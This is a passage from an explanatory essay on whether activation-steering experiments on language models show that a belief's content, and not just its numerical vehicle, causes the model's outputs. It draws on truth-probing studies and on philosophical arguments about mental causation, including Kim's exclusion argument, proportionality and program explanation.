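# Does steering a language model's activations show that beliefs cause behavior through their content?

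## What does it mean for a belief to cause something through its content?

Activation steering changes a language model's output by adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while it runs. Researchers have built such vectors from the differences between a model's activations on true statements and on false ones, and adding the vector can flip whether the model labels a statement true or false. Results like these bear on an old dispute in the philosophy of mind. Philosophers have found it hard to show that what people believe affects what they do, even though it seems obvious. A brain state moves the body, but perhaps it would have moved the body in the same way if it had been about something else, or about nothing. In a language model, experimenters can change the internal state directly and observe what happens. Whether that settles anything depends on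 a few distinctions, most of them older than language models.

### Contents and vehicles

A belief is an attitude to a proposition, which is something true or false, such as that Rome is in Italy. One proposition can be the object of several attitudes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that believing the house is on fire is quite different from intending to bring it about. A homeowner who believes it and an arsonist who intends it might act differently, even though the proposition is the same.

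The content of an attitude is its proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes content as whatever someone says, thinks, believes, desires or hopes for. Everyday explanations of action rely heavily on content. *How Can Content Have Causal Role?*, a set of lecture notes on meaning, describes a speaker who goes to the fridge because they want Jim to drink a beer and believe there is one in it. If the speaker had wanted Jim to eat gelato, they would have driven downtown. Both desires are about Jim and differ only in their content, and the action changes with it.

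A content's vehicle is whatever carries it, such as ink on a page, a sequence of sounds, a pattern of firing neurons, or a pattern of activations in a network. Contents and vehicles vary independently. "Rome is in Italy" and "Rom liegt in Italien" are different vehicles with the same content. The letters "Gift" on a box mean a present in English and poison in German, so one vehicle can carry different contents.

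Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often don't distinguish an internal state from its content. Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" sometimes refers to a direction in a model's activations and sometimes to a thing in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. "Representation" is similarly ambiguous. Landau and Keren (2026) observe in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that machine learning researchers usually use it to mean an internal encoding that is useful for some operation, while philosophers require the state both to correlate with something outside the system and to play the right role within it. Researchers who report a "representation of truth" may therefore have found a state with content, or only activations that differ between true and false sentences.

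According to Williams and colleagues, vehicles act on other vehicles and eventually generate the system's behavior, while content makes sense of that cascade. On this description, vehicles do all the causing, so it is fair to wonder whether content does anything besides make the process intelligible.

### Causing in virtue of a property

Saying that a belief caused an action doesn't specify which of the belief's properties mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) illustrates the point with a square paperweight dropped into soft clay. The dent gets its shape from the paperweight's shape and its depth from the paperweight's mass. The paperweight's color and price affect neither.

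In 1988, the philosopher Fred Dretske gave the standard example of the difference between a meaningful event causing something and its meaning causing it. A soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. In the version in *Causal Role of Phenomenal Consciousness* (de Sá Pereira, 2022), she sings the words "I love you". The pitch and amplitude of her singing belong to the vehicle, and the meaning of the words is the content. The glass would have shattered even if the same sounds had meant something else, so the singing caused the shattering but its meaning did not.

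The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* distinguishes efficacy, which events have, from relevance, which properties of events have. Suppose Alice's sneeze is both a loud noise and an emission of a virus, and it gives Bob a cold. The loud noise caused the cold, since the noise and the emission are the same event, but only the property of being an emission of a virus was relevant to the cold.

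The same entry offers a test. Call the candidate property of the cause F and the property of the effect G. F is relevant to G only if three things hold:

1. G would have been absent if F had been absent.
2. Where both were absent, G would have occurred if F had occurred.
3. F does not merely accompany some other property that does the real work.

The meaning of what the soprano sings fails the first condition, because the glass would break without it. A fire near a lump of wax gives off both heat and smoke, so it can be true that the wax would not have melted without the smoke, even though the heat is what melts it. A property can therefore pass a simple "would it have happened otherwise?" check just because it occurs together with the real cause. Content might well be like that, since it tends to occur together with some vehicle. Even meeting all three conditions would not settle the question,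 because they are only necessary conditions and don't explain what makes them hold.

Whether the meaning of words is causally relevant depends on which effect we are explaining. The meaning of "I love you" does nothing to the glass, but the words may make a man in the third row blush, and their meaning seems to matter a good deal there because he understands English. It is harder to see how meaning matters to the processes inside him. Sound becomes nerve impulses, and each neuron responds to the chemical and electrical signals that reach it. No neuron understands English, so at each step the meaning seems as irrelevant as it was to the glass.

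Donald Davidson, whose work set off much of the modern debate, rejected the question. He held that one event simply causes another, and that properties or descriptions matter only when someone explains the causation. On this view, asking whether an event had its effect because it was mental or because it was physical makes no more sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, than asking whether the effect stemmed from the event's description in English or in German. Critics, including Jaegwon Kim, replied that this misses the point, since everyone in the dispute already grants that mental events have physical effects. I think the soprano example supports the critics.

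When a singer's voice shatters a glass, a physicist can test whether the pitch or the words mattered by changing one and keeping the other the same. The glass survives only when the pitch changes. So the pitch mattered, whether we call it a property of the singing or a way of describing it.

### Content epiphenomenalism

Content epiphenomenalism is the view that states with content cause behavior, but that having that content makes no difference to what they cause. *It Is What You Think*, a paper on the causal role of thought, quotes a 1990 passage in which Dretske states the worry that an event can have a meaning and affect the things around it, while its meaning does not help explain those effects. Dretske hoped to answer this worry with his own theory of content.

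The older doctrine called simply epiphenomenalism is more drastic, since it holds that mental events cause nothing at all, not even other mental events. A content epiphenomenalist can agree that the belief about the fridge got the speaker out of the chair, but she denies that its being about the fridge had any part in this.

The view is also separate from any claim about consciousness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Gus smiles because of the way his food tastes, while Lilian takes a particular route to school because of what she believes. Gus's example concerns how something feels, and Lilian's concerns what a state represents. de Sá Pereira applies the soprano example to feeling: if the painfulness of a burn is related to the firing of neurons as the meaning is to the soprano's notes, then the neurons cause the hand to pull away and the painfulness has no effect.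 Someone could accept that about pain and still hold that the contents of beliefs matter, or accept it about beliefs but not pain. One can therefore ask whether the content of a language model's state makes a difference without first deciding whether the model feels anything.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, often several thousand numbers long. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer typically has an attention part, which brings information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

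Each of the two parts computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, rather than replacing that vector. The vector at any position is therefore a running total of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

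A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one text to the next. The activations, which include the residual stream, are computed as the model processes a particular text. Steering changes the activations but not the weights.

A vector with 4,000 entries can represent a point or a direction in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A simple probe measures how far a point lies along a direction by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products, then compares the result with a threshold. To train a probe for truth, a researcher records a model's activations on many statements, labels each statement true or false, and uses an algorithm to find the direction that best separates the two groups of activations. A direction that does separate them is called a truth direction.

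In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, presented evidence that probes could detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell described their work as extracting the model's "internal belief". As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state carrying information is a belief only if the system uses it and it drives behavior appropriate to its content. Probes may also pick up spurious correlations. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows as models get larger. A successful probe is a reason to investigate further, and steering is one way to do so.

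### Adding a vector

The formula for steering is short:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at some layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets how strongly to push h along v. A negative α pushes h the opposite way. The later layers receive the result, h′, in place of h.

Suppose that the residual stream had three entries instead of thousands, and that at the end of the sentence "Rome is in Spain" it stood at h = (1, −2, 3). Let the truth direction be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a vector of length 1. A probe along v gives 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = −1. With the threshold at zero, that counts as false. Now steer with α = 3:

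h′ = (1, −2, 3) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.8, 0.4, 3)

The probe now gives 2.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2, which counts as true. The third entry has not changed because v is zero there.

Adding three units of a vector of length 1 raises the reading along that vector by exactly three in any network, even one with random weights, so the new probe reading is not a discovery. How the later layers use h′ is more interesting. Suppose they compute the score for the token "True" by adding the first two entries, and the score for "False" by halving the third. Steering raises the "True" score from −1 to 3.2 and leaves the "False" score at 1.5. If these are the only two tokens available, the probability of "True" rises from about 8 percent to about 85 percent.

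This arithmetic makes no reference to Rome, Spain or truth. The same numbers would give the same probabilities if v had come from sentences about cheese. This is the same problem as in the soprano example, and it is why a successful steering experiment does not by itself refute content epiphenomenalism.

### Three claims about a steered model

Someone who says that steering "changed the model's belief, and so changed its answer" may be making any of three claims.

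- The difference claim: adding the vector makes a difference to the output.
- The use claim: later computation uses the changed state as its supposed content requires.
- The content claim: the output changes because of the content.

The difference claim is the easiest to test, by running the model with and without the vector and comparing the outputs. It is also weak, since adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the outputs somehow.

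The use claim requires much more. Suppose that steering makes a model answer "True" to "Rome is in Spain". If the altered state has the content that Rome is in Spain, and later computation uses that content, then other answers should change too. The model should say Spanish when asked which language the signs in Rome's main railway station are in. If it still says Italian, the vector may only have raised the score of the word "True". Research on introspection in language models faces a similar problem. Williams and colleagues report that Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined experiments in which Lindsey, at Anthropic, injected states into a model. Lederman and Mahowald argued that the experiments showed the model could detect that some intervention had occurred, but not that it had direct access to the content of the injected state.

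Even a perfect fit between a belief's content and its effect does not show that the belief caused the effect through its content. Suppose a soprano shatters a glass by singing the words "let the glass break" at a high pitch. The effect matches the meaning of the words, but only the pitch breaks the glass. One such match could be a coincidence, whereas a trained network whose answers fit a content across hundreds of different questions would need some other explanation. The content might make a causal difference, or training might have arranged the internal states that carry the content so that they behave as if it did.

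## What do truth-steering experiments do, and what do they establish?

Before researchers can steer a model toward "true" or "false", they have to find a direction to steer along. Most follow a recipe like this:

1. Write true statements and false statements that are otherwise as alike as possible, such as "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in Italy".
2. Run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer and one token, often the full stop.
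3. Average the activations for the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Some researchers train a probe instead and use the probe's direction.
4. Try several layers and strengths on spare prompts and keep the combination that works best.
5. Add the vector while the model processes new prompts, and compare its outputs with and without the vector.

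The choice in step 3 matters more than it may seem. Here is an invented example with only two activations per statement.

| Statement | Activations |
|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (4, 1) |
| Rome is in Italy (true) | (6, 3) |
| Tokyo is in Italy (false) | (1, 0) |
| Rome is in Japan (false) | (3, 2) |

The activations for the true statements average (5, 2) and those for the false ones average (2, 1), so the difference of means is (3, 1). Adding it to the activations for "Rome is in Japan" gives (3, 2) + (3, 1) = (6, 3), the activations for the true statement "Rome is in Italy".

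A probe would pick a different direction. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 3 for both true statements and 1 for both false ones, so a probe along (1, −1) with a threshold of 2 classifies all four correctly. Adding (1, −1) to "Rome is in Japan" raises the probe's reading from 1 to 3, but it also moves the activations to (4, 1), which is where "Tokyo is in Japan" lies. The edit has changed the city as well as the truth value, because the probe's direction is the truth step (3, 1) minus the step from Tokyo to Rome, (2, 2). The direction works well for detecting truth, since the city doesn't affect the reading, but poorly for changing a statement's truth value while keeping the city the same.

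In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) described this weakness in logistic regression, a common method for training probes, and recommended the difference of means for steering. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a related problem with probes trained without regularization, a penalty that keeps their weights small. These probes favor features that are unfaithful when researchers intervene on them.

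Marks and Tegmark measured how far an edit moves the model's answers on false statements toward its answers on true ones. Suppose the model's probability of answering "TRUE" minus its probability of answering "FALSE" averages 0.8 on true statements and −0.6 on false ones, and the edit raises the average on false statements to 0.5. The edit has then closed 1.1 of a gap of 1.4, or 79 percent. This fraction is 0 when the edit does nothing and 1 when the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

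### Two experiments from 2023

To find out where to steer LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, Marks and Tegmark gave a model a prompt asking whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. They then replaced its activations, one layer and position at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how the answer changed. Replacements affected the answer in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encoded the model's answer. They steered at the end of the statement because they hypothesized that the model stores information about the whole statement there.

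They also took their directions from one subject and tested them on another. The test statements were all claims about Spanish words, such as the true one that "carne" means "meat". The table gives the fraction of the gap that each edit closed in models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
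|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Steering with a vector built from sentences about the locations of cities almost completely reversed the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary. Logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as this vector did, but in the smaller model, steering with the logistic regression direction had at most about half the effect.

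The directions from likely and unlikely text are harder to explain. That text made no factual claims and ended in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable, according to a LLaMA model. Yet the difference of means closed 70 percent of the gap from false to true in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, but they list the strength of this effect among the questions they could not answer. The truth vectors did better, which is some evidence that they represent more than probability. Still, this edit shows that a vector built without any true or false statements can cause a large shift toward "TRUE".

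In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered the answers a model writes in its own words. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe on LLaMA-7B's activations picked out true answers about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions, so the activations seemed to contain information that didn't appear in its answers.

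Each layer's attention part has several heads that work in parallel. Li and colleagues trained a probe on every head and chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. At each token of the answer, they shifted each chosen head's activations toward "true" by 15 times their standard deviation along that head's truth direction. On LLaMA-7B, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 30.5 to 43.5 percent. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, it rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The same directions also produced smaller gains on three other question sets that had not been used to find them.

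The researchers scored informativeness because a model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", and stronger steering made LLaMA give that reply more often. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers, accuracy rose only from 25.7 to 25.9 percent. It reached 28.8 percent in a run that used more of the questions to find the directions. Some of the improvement in the written answers may therefore come from a change in how the model answers, with little change in which claims it rates as more probable.

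### Newer results

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose one reason a network that predicts text would separate true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a network that distinguishes the two kinds of text will predict the next statement better. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It memorized individual facts within a few steps and then, much more slowly, learned to separate true from false along a line. If large models learn in the same way, their truth directions help them predict how accurate the coming text will be.

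Recent steering results are more mixed than those from 2023. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), domain-specific directions steered the model substantially better than general ones, but still shifted its answers by only 0.05 on average on the paper's measure. The effect grew with the model's initial confidence. The edits seemed to strengthen correct answers the model already favored rather than turn wrong answers into right ones.

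*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes steering Qwen2-7B-Instruct along a learned "correctness" direction on 617 TruthfulQA questions held back from training. Steering along random directions changed the error rate by only 0.8 percentage points, and steering along directions perpendicular to the learned one changed it by 0.3. The paper presents this as evidence that the learned direction helps produce the output, but limits the claim to one direction at one layer.

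*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports a cleaner result for a different sort of belief. The models it studied were tuned to make recommendations as a Bayesian assistant would, by updating on evidence. The researchers averaged the activations from 500 examples of a given belief and inserted the average into the model. The recommendation changed to the one the new belief implied, whereas inserting a random vector barely changed it. In the upper layers, a probe could still decode the belief, but inserting a different one there no longer steered the recommendation. So a probe can find information at a layer where changing it has no effect on what the model does.

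### From edits to representations

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use this kind of evidence in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to argue that language models have internal representations. They check whether models meet conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. One condition is that a state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Successful probes are evidence that models meet this condition. Another is that the state must help cause the system's behavior, and successful edits are evidence that models meet it.

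Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that. To check, researchers edited the activations so that a square changed, for example, from black to white. The model's predicted moves then changed to fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model itself uses the board state that the probe found.

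Truth steering supports the same step, though I think less strongly if the model can only answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". Editing an Othello square should make particular moves legal and others illegal, and editing a different square should have a different result. With only two possible answers, an edit that just makes the word "TRUE" more likely can look like success.

The argument is also compatible with content epiphenomenalism. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the states that probes find are "epiphenomenal", by which they mean whether those states have any effect on the output. Edits can show that they do, but content epiphenomenalists already accept this. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, which they think would also require stable dispositions to act.

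### Truth and its correlates

Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier given a reason to doubt that probes find truth at all. Marks and Tegmark report that the two examined Azaria and Mitchell's probes and found that the probes failed on statements containing the word "not".

A probe could track how closely the names in a statement are associated instead of whether the statement is true. "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in "Paris is not in France", which is false, as in "Paris is in France", which is true. Such a probe would get the plain statements right and the negated ones wrong.

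Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations, as it would be if the model were encoding association. In later layers the two directions lined up, as they would if it were encoding truth. Researchers can guard against mistaking association for truth by including negated statements when they build the direction, because association then no longer favors the true ones. In the same model, this raised the false-to-true effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85.

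This precaution does not rule out other correlates of truth. Because Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements, they could not distinguish truth from what people commonly believe or what someone could verify. A direction for "commonly believed" might give the same results on all their statements. To distinguish truth from common belief, researchers need cases where the two differ, and TruthfulQA contains many.

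A vector might also carry information about the next token. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) raises this as a confound in belief steering. The states it studies always contain information about the next token, so an edit might have its effect through that information alone.

### Random vectors and unreliable ones

Any sufficiently large push disturbs a network, so experimenters compare their vector with random vectors of the same length. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, explains that in a space with 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the vector under test. It moves the activations just as far, but almost none of that movement is in the tested direction. Srivastav was steering the language a model writes in. At one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, the chosen vector made 99.4 percent of the output characters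 Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for the random vectors.

Li and colleagues also tried steering along a random direction. This left the share of true and informative answers at 31.2 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for the difference-of-means direction. They tuned the strength of each direction separately, so the comparison did not control for the length of the added vector.

A comparison with random vectors can rule out that any push would have had the same effect, but it can't rule out that the chosen vector works through a correlate of truth, because a random vector is unlikely to point along any feature the model uses. The likely-text vector was a much harder test of Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, and in the smaller model it closed more than half of the gap both ways.

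Steering that works on average can also fail on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behavior and personality of AI assistants. All seven of their methods for building vectors worked on average, but steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

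Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. When they point in different directions, a researcher can still average them and add the result to the model's activations, but the model may have no single direction for that behavior. Braun and colleagues tested only one model, and the datasets were not about factual truth, so their failure rates may not apply to truth steering. Those rates still show why researchers who report an average effect should also report the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

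### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that we cannot tell from a vector's effects on behavior whether it is the model's direction for truth, even if it works reliably and beats every control.

For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that records how strongly each score responds to each activation. Suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

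J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model just as v does. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so if there is one such alternative, there are infinitely many.

The toy network that classified "Rome is in Spain" in the previous section computed the score for "True" by adding the first two activations and the score for "False" by halving the third. The truth direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0), which raises the "True" score by 1.4 for each unit of strength. The vector (1, −1, 0) changes neither score, so adding five copies of it to the truth direction gives a vector, (5.6, −4.2, 0), that still raises "True" by 1.4. But this new vector is perpendicular to the truth direction, because 5.6 × 0.6 − 4.2 × 0.8 = 0. Steering with it would therefore flip the model's answer without changing the reading of a probe along the truth direction.

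Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built steering vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, added random perpendicular vectors to them, and scored the models' output with classifiers. For truthfulness, the scores with and without the random vectors differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average.

Some of their other results fit less well. In a test on familiar kinds of prompts, the difference for truthfulness rose to about 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to noise in the classifier. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved the model's raw output scores by a distance of 118, slightly more than the 113 for the original truthfulness steering. The two edits had different effects on the model, even if they looked alike to a classifier.

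The mathematical argument is sound for small pushes, but it doesn't rule out that a particular component of a steering vector produces the effect. Pushes that differ only in their sideways component move a train equally well along its track, because they have the same forward component. Likewise, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (5.6, −4.2, 0) share the component (0.7, 0.7, 0), and the rest of each vector has no effect on the scores. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that the whole of a steering vector is the model's direction for truth. Since J varies from prompt to prompt, a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another, so more varied tests can narrow down the candidates.

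### What a successful edit licenses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about the insides of models using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The bottom rung covers associations, such as that the activations at some layer predict whether a statement is true. The middle rung covers interventions, such as that changing those activations changes the model's answers, on average, over a set of prompts. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as that the model would have correctly answered a particular prompt it got wrong if those activations had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret roughly half as going beyond what the method had established.

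Probing gives evidence of association, while steering gives evidence about the effects of interventions. Joshi and colleagues call a successful steering vector a control handle. The claim that the model represents honesty or truth is stronger, because it means that the vector corresponds to a variable the model computes with. Steering alone doesn't show this, since the vector might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut the model doesn't normally take. To support this claim, they would also want evidence that the vector works on new kinds of prompts, that its effects are specific, and ideally that edits with it combine properly with the model's other computations.

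A well-controlled truth edit shows that, in a particular model and on a particular kind of prompt, adding a vector v with strength α at a given layer and set of positions raises the probability of "TRUE" by a certain amount, while adding random vectors of the same length does not. Marks and Tegmark can claim somewhat more, since their directions carried over from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words. But an edit does not show that v is the model's only truth direction, that the model relies on v without steering, or that v represents truth rather than something correlated with it.

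A successful edit establishes only the difference claim. Transfer to new subjects is some evidence for the use claim, but researchers need further tests to show whether later computation uses the edited state. Even if they ruled out every correlate, the content claim would remain open, because the network's arithmetic would be the same whatever content v carried.

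## If the network's arithmetic settles the output, is any work left for content?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a similar argument about brains. If the firing of neurons is enough to move a hand, a mental property distinct from that firing seems to play no part in causing the movement. Kim was arguing against nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical properties but are not identical to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls his argument the leading objection to that view.

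### Kim's argument

The exclusion argument has four premises:

1. Distinctness: mental properties are not identical to physical properties.
2. Supervenience: nothing can differ mentally without also differing physically, so every mental property depends on some physical property that guarantees it.
3. Causal closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. No systematic overdetermination: actions do not routinely have two independent causes, each sufficient alone.

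Suppose Ann wants coffee and reaches for a cup. By closure, something physical, presumably a state of her brain, was enough to move her arm. By supervenience, her wanting coffee depends on that brain state. By distinctness, wanting coffee is a different property from being in that state. Kim then applies the exclusion principle, that an effect with a sufficient cause has no further, distinct cause unless it is genuinely overdetermined. A prisoner's death is overdetermined if two bullets from a firing squad hit him at once and either would have killed him. Ann's reach is not overdetermined in this way, so her wanting coffee did not cause it.

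On this reasoning, thoughts don't cause other thoughts either. For Ann's desire to produce an intention, it would have to produce the brain state the intention depends on, and her earlier brain states are already enough to produce that state.

In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) restates the problem as four claims that cannot all be true. Mental properties are distinct from the physical properties that guarantee them. Every event has a complete causal explanation in physical terms. Some events have causal explanations in mental terms. A complete explanation in terms of one set of properties rules out an explanation in terms of any others. Anyone who wants to keep mental causation has to give up one of the other three claims.

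### The same argument for one forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the network, from the input text to the probabilities for the next token. Suppose that a prompt states that Rome is in Italy and then asks, "Is Rome in Italy?" At some middle layer, the residual stream carries the content that Rome is in Italy, and at the end of the pass "yes" gets a probability of 88 percent. Kim's premises now become:

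1. Distinctness: carrying that content is not the same property as having those particular numbers, since other numbers could carry it.
2. Supervenience: if the weights and the model's history and surroundings stay the same, the content cannot differ unless the activations do.
3. Closure: the activations at that layer, across all token positions, together with the weights, fix the output probabilities.
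4. No systematic overdetermination: the content does not give "yes" a second, independent push.

It follows that the content did not cause the 88 percent. The same reasoning applies to contents inside the network. The numbers at layer 10 and the weights determine the numbers at layer 20, so the content of a state about Rome at layer 10 does not cause a state about the Italian language at layer 20.

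Closure looks even safer here than it does for a brain. Nobody can calculate Ann's reach from her neurons, but anyone who has the weights can calculate the 88 percent without knowing that the prompt was about Rome. (The argument is about the probabilities, not about which token the software then picks.)

### Making content a physical property

The simplest reply is to deny that having the content and having the activations are distinct properties. If carrying the content that Rome is in Italy just is having certain activations, then there is only one property, and no second one competes with it to cause the output.

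But very different states can share a content. A model whose vectors have 2,048 entries and one whose vectors have 4,096 entries cannot share a vector, but both might represent that Rome is in Italy. So might a person, whose brain has no activation vectors. A defender of identity can limit the claim to one model at a time and say that in this model the content is this range of activations. Then two models that agree about Rome share no single physical property that explains why both answer "yes".

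Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, complains that identifying mental states with physical states avoids the original problem, which was how mental states could have effects while being different from physical states. That is a little unfair to someone who sees no good reason to think they are different. The usual reason is multiple realization, the fact that many physical states can underlie one mental state, and it applies to language models at least as well as to brains.

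### Allowing more than one cause

Another reply is to reject the exclusion principle. Yablo imagines a pigeon that pecks only at patches that are both red and round. Being red and round is sufficient for a peck, and being red is a distinct property, but nobody would conclude that the redness was irrelevant. The redness is part of the sufficient condition, so it isn't a competing cause.

The comparison with firing squads also looks weak. List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* points out that in a real case of overdetermination, each cause could have occurred without the other. For example, one soldier might have missed. But if a brain state guarantees a mental property, we can't ask what would have happened if the brain state had occurred without it. Kim could have blocked this reply with an exact account of overdetermination, but *Kim on Causal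 Exclusion*, a critique of his argument, objects that he never offers one.

Still, rejecting the exclusion principle doesn't show that content matters. Even without the principle, the meaning of the soprano's words has nothing to do with the glass breaking. Defenders of content need an account of what makes a property causally relevant. Interventionists have one, since they define causes by what happens when someone changes them, but Weslake argues that using it against exclusion exposes a limitation in their theory.

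### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave such an account in papers published in 1988 and 1990. Suppose a sealed flask cracks when the water inside boils. A particular molecule broke the first bond in the glass, but the water's temperature guaranteed that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature "programs for" the crack. It is causally relevant, although only the molecule's impact is efficacious.

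Content might program for an answer in the same way. If the model's state carries the content that Rome is in Italy, some vector that leads to "yes" was bound to be present, whichever one it was.

On this reply, only the vehicle has causal efficacy, and the standard for relevance is also rather easy to meet. Being in some state that makes "yes" likely guarantees that a suitable vector is present, but citing that property doesn't explain why the model answered "yes". The comparison with temperature is also imperfect, because water at a high temperature just is water with fast-moving molecules, whereas representing Rome doesn't by itself guarantee numbers that lead to "yes". Training has to establish that connection, and a content epiphenomenalist will say that training arranged the numbers and the content only accompanied them.

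### Proportional causes

Yablo's own account, which he first gave in 1992, starts from the idea that a cause should fit its effect. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet target. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo holds that it is better to cite the target's being red as the cause than its being scarlet. He also makes the stronger claim that "the scarlet caused her to peck" is false, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

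Yablo states the exact condition in terms of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred if the first had been present without the second. Yablo requires that a cause not be screened off by any part of itself, and that it screen off anything it is part of. Red is part of scarlet in this sense, because being scarlet is being red and something more. If Ann would have winced however her brain had realized her pain, the pain screens off the particular brain state and is the better candidate for the cause.

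Two objections target the comparison with color. Red is a determinable, and scarlet and crimson are its determinates, or specific ways of being red. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that, on two common accounts of the mind, mental and physical properties aren't related in this way. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable. A vector in the residual stream seems to break that rule, because it can carry information about a sentence's topic, language and truth.

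McDonnell argues in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* that if causes have to be proportional, many ordinary causal claims are false, including ones that have nothing to do with colors. It would be false that hemlock killed Socrates, since another poison would have done so just as well. Or suppose Suzy throws the only rock at a window, and Billy, who never misses, would have thrown it if she hadn't. The window would have broken without Suzy, so a strict defender of proportionality has to say that "a child's throw" broke it, rather than Suzy's throw.

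The same applies to steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath argued that many different vectors steer a model equally well. On the strict view, then, adding the particular vector a researcher chose would not be the cause of the new answer, which is hard to believe when the researcher has just added it and watched the answer change.

McDonnell recommends treating proportionality as a mark of a good explanation, not as a test of what causes what. That seems right in Suzy's case. But Kim's argument was about causes, and on McDonnell's view the exact vector could remain a cause even when content is the best thing to mention.

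### Four vectors and two answers

List and Menzies reach a similar result from a definition of causation as difference-making. A property F makes a difference to an effect G if two things are true:

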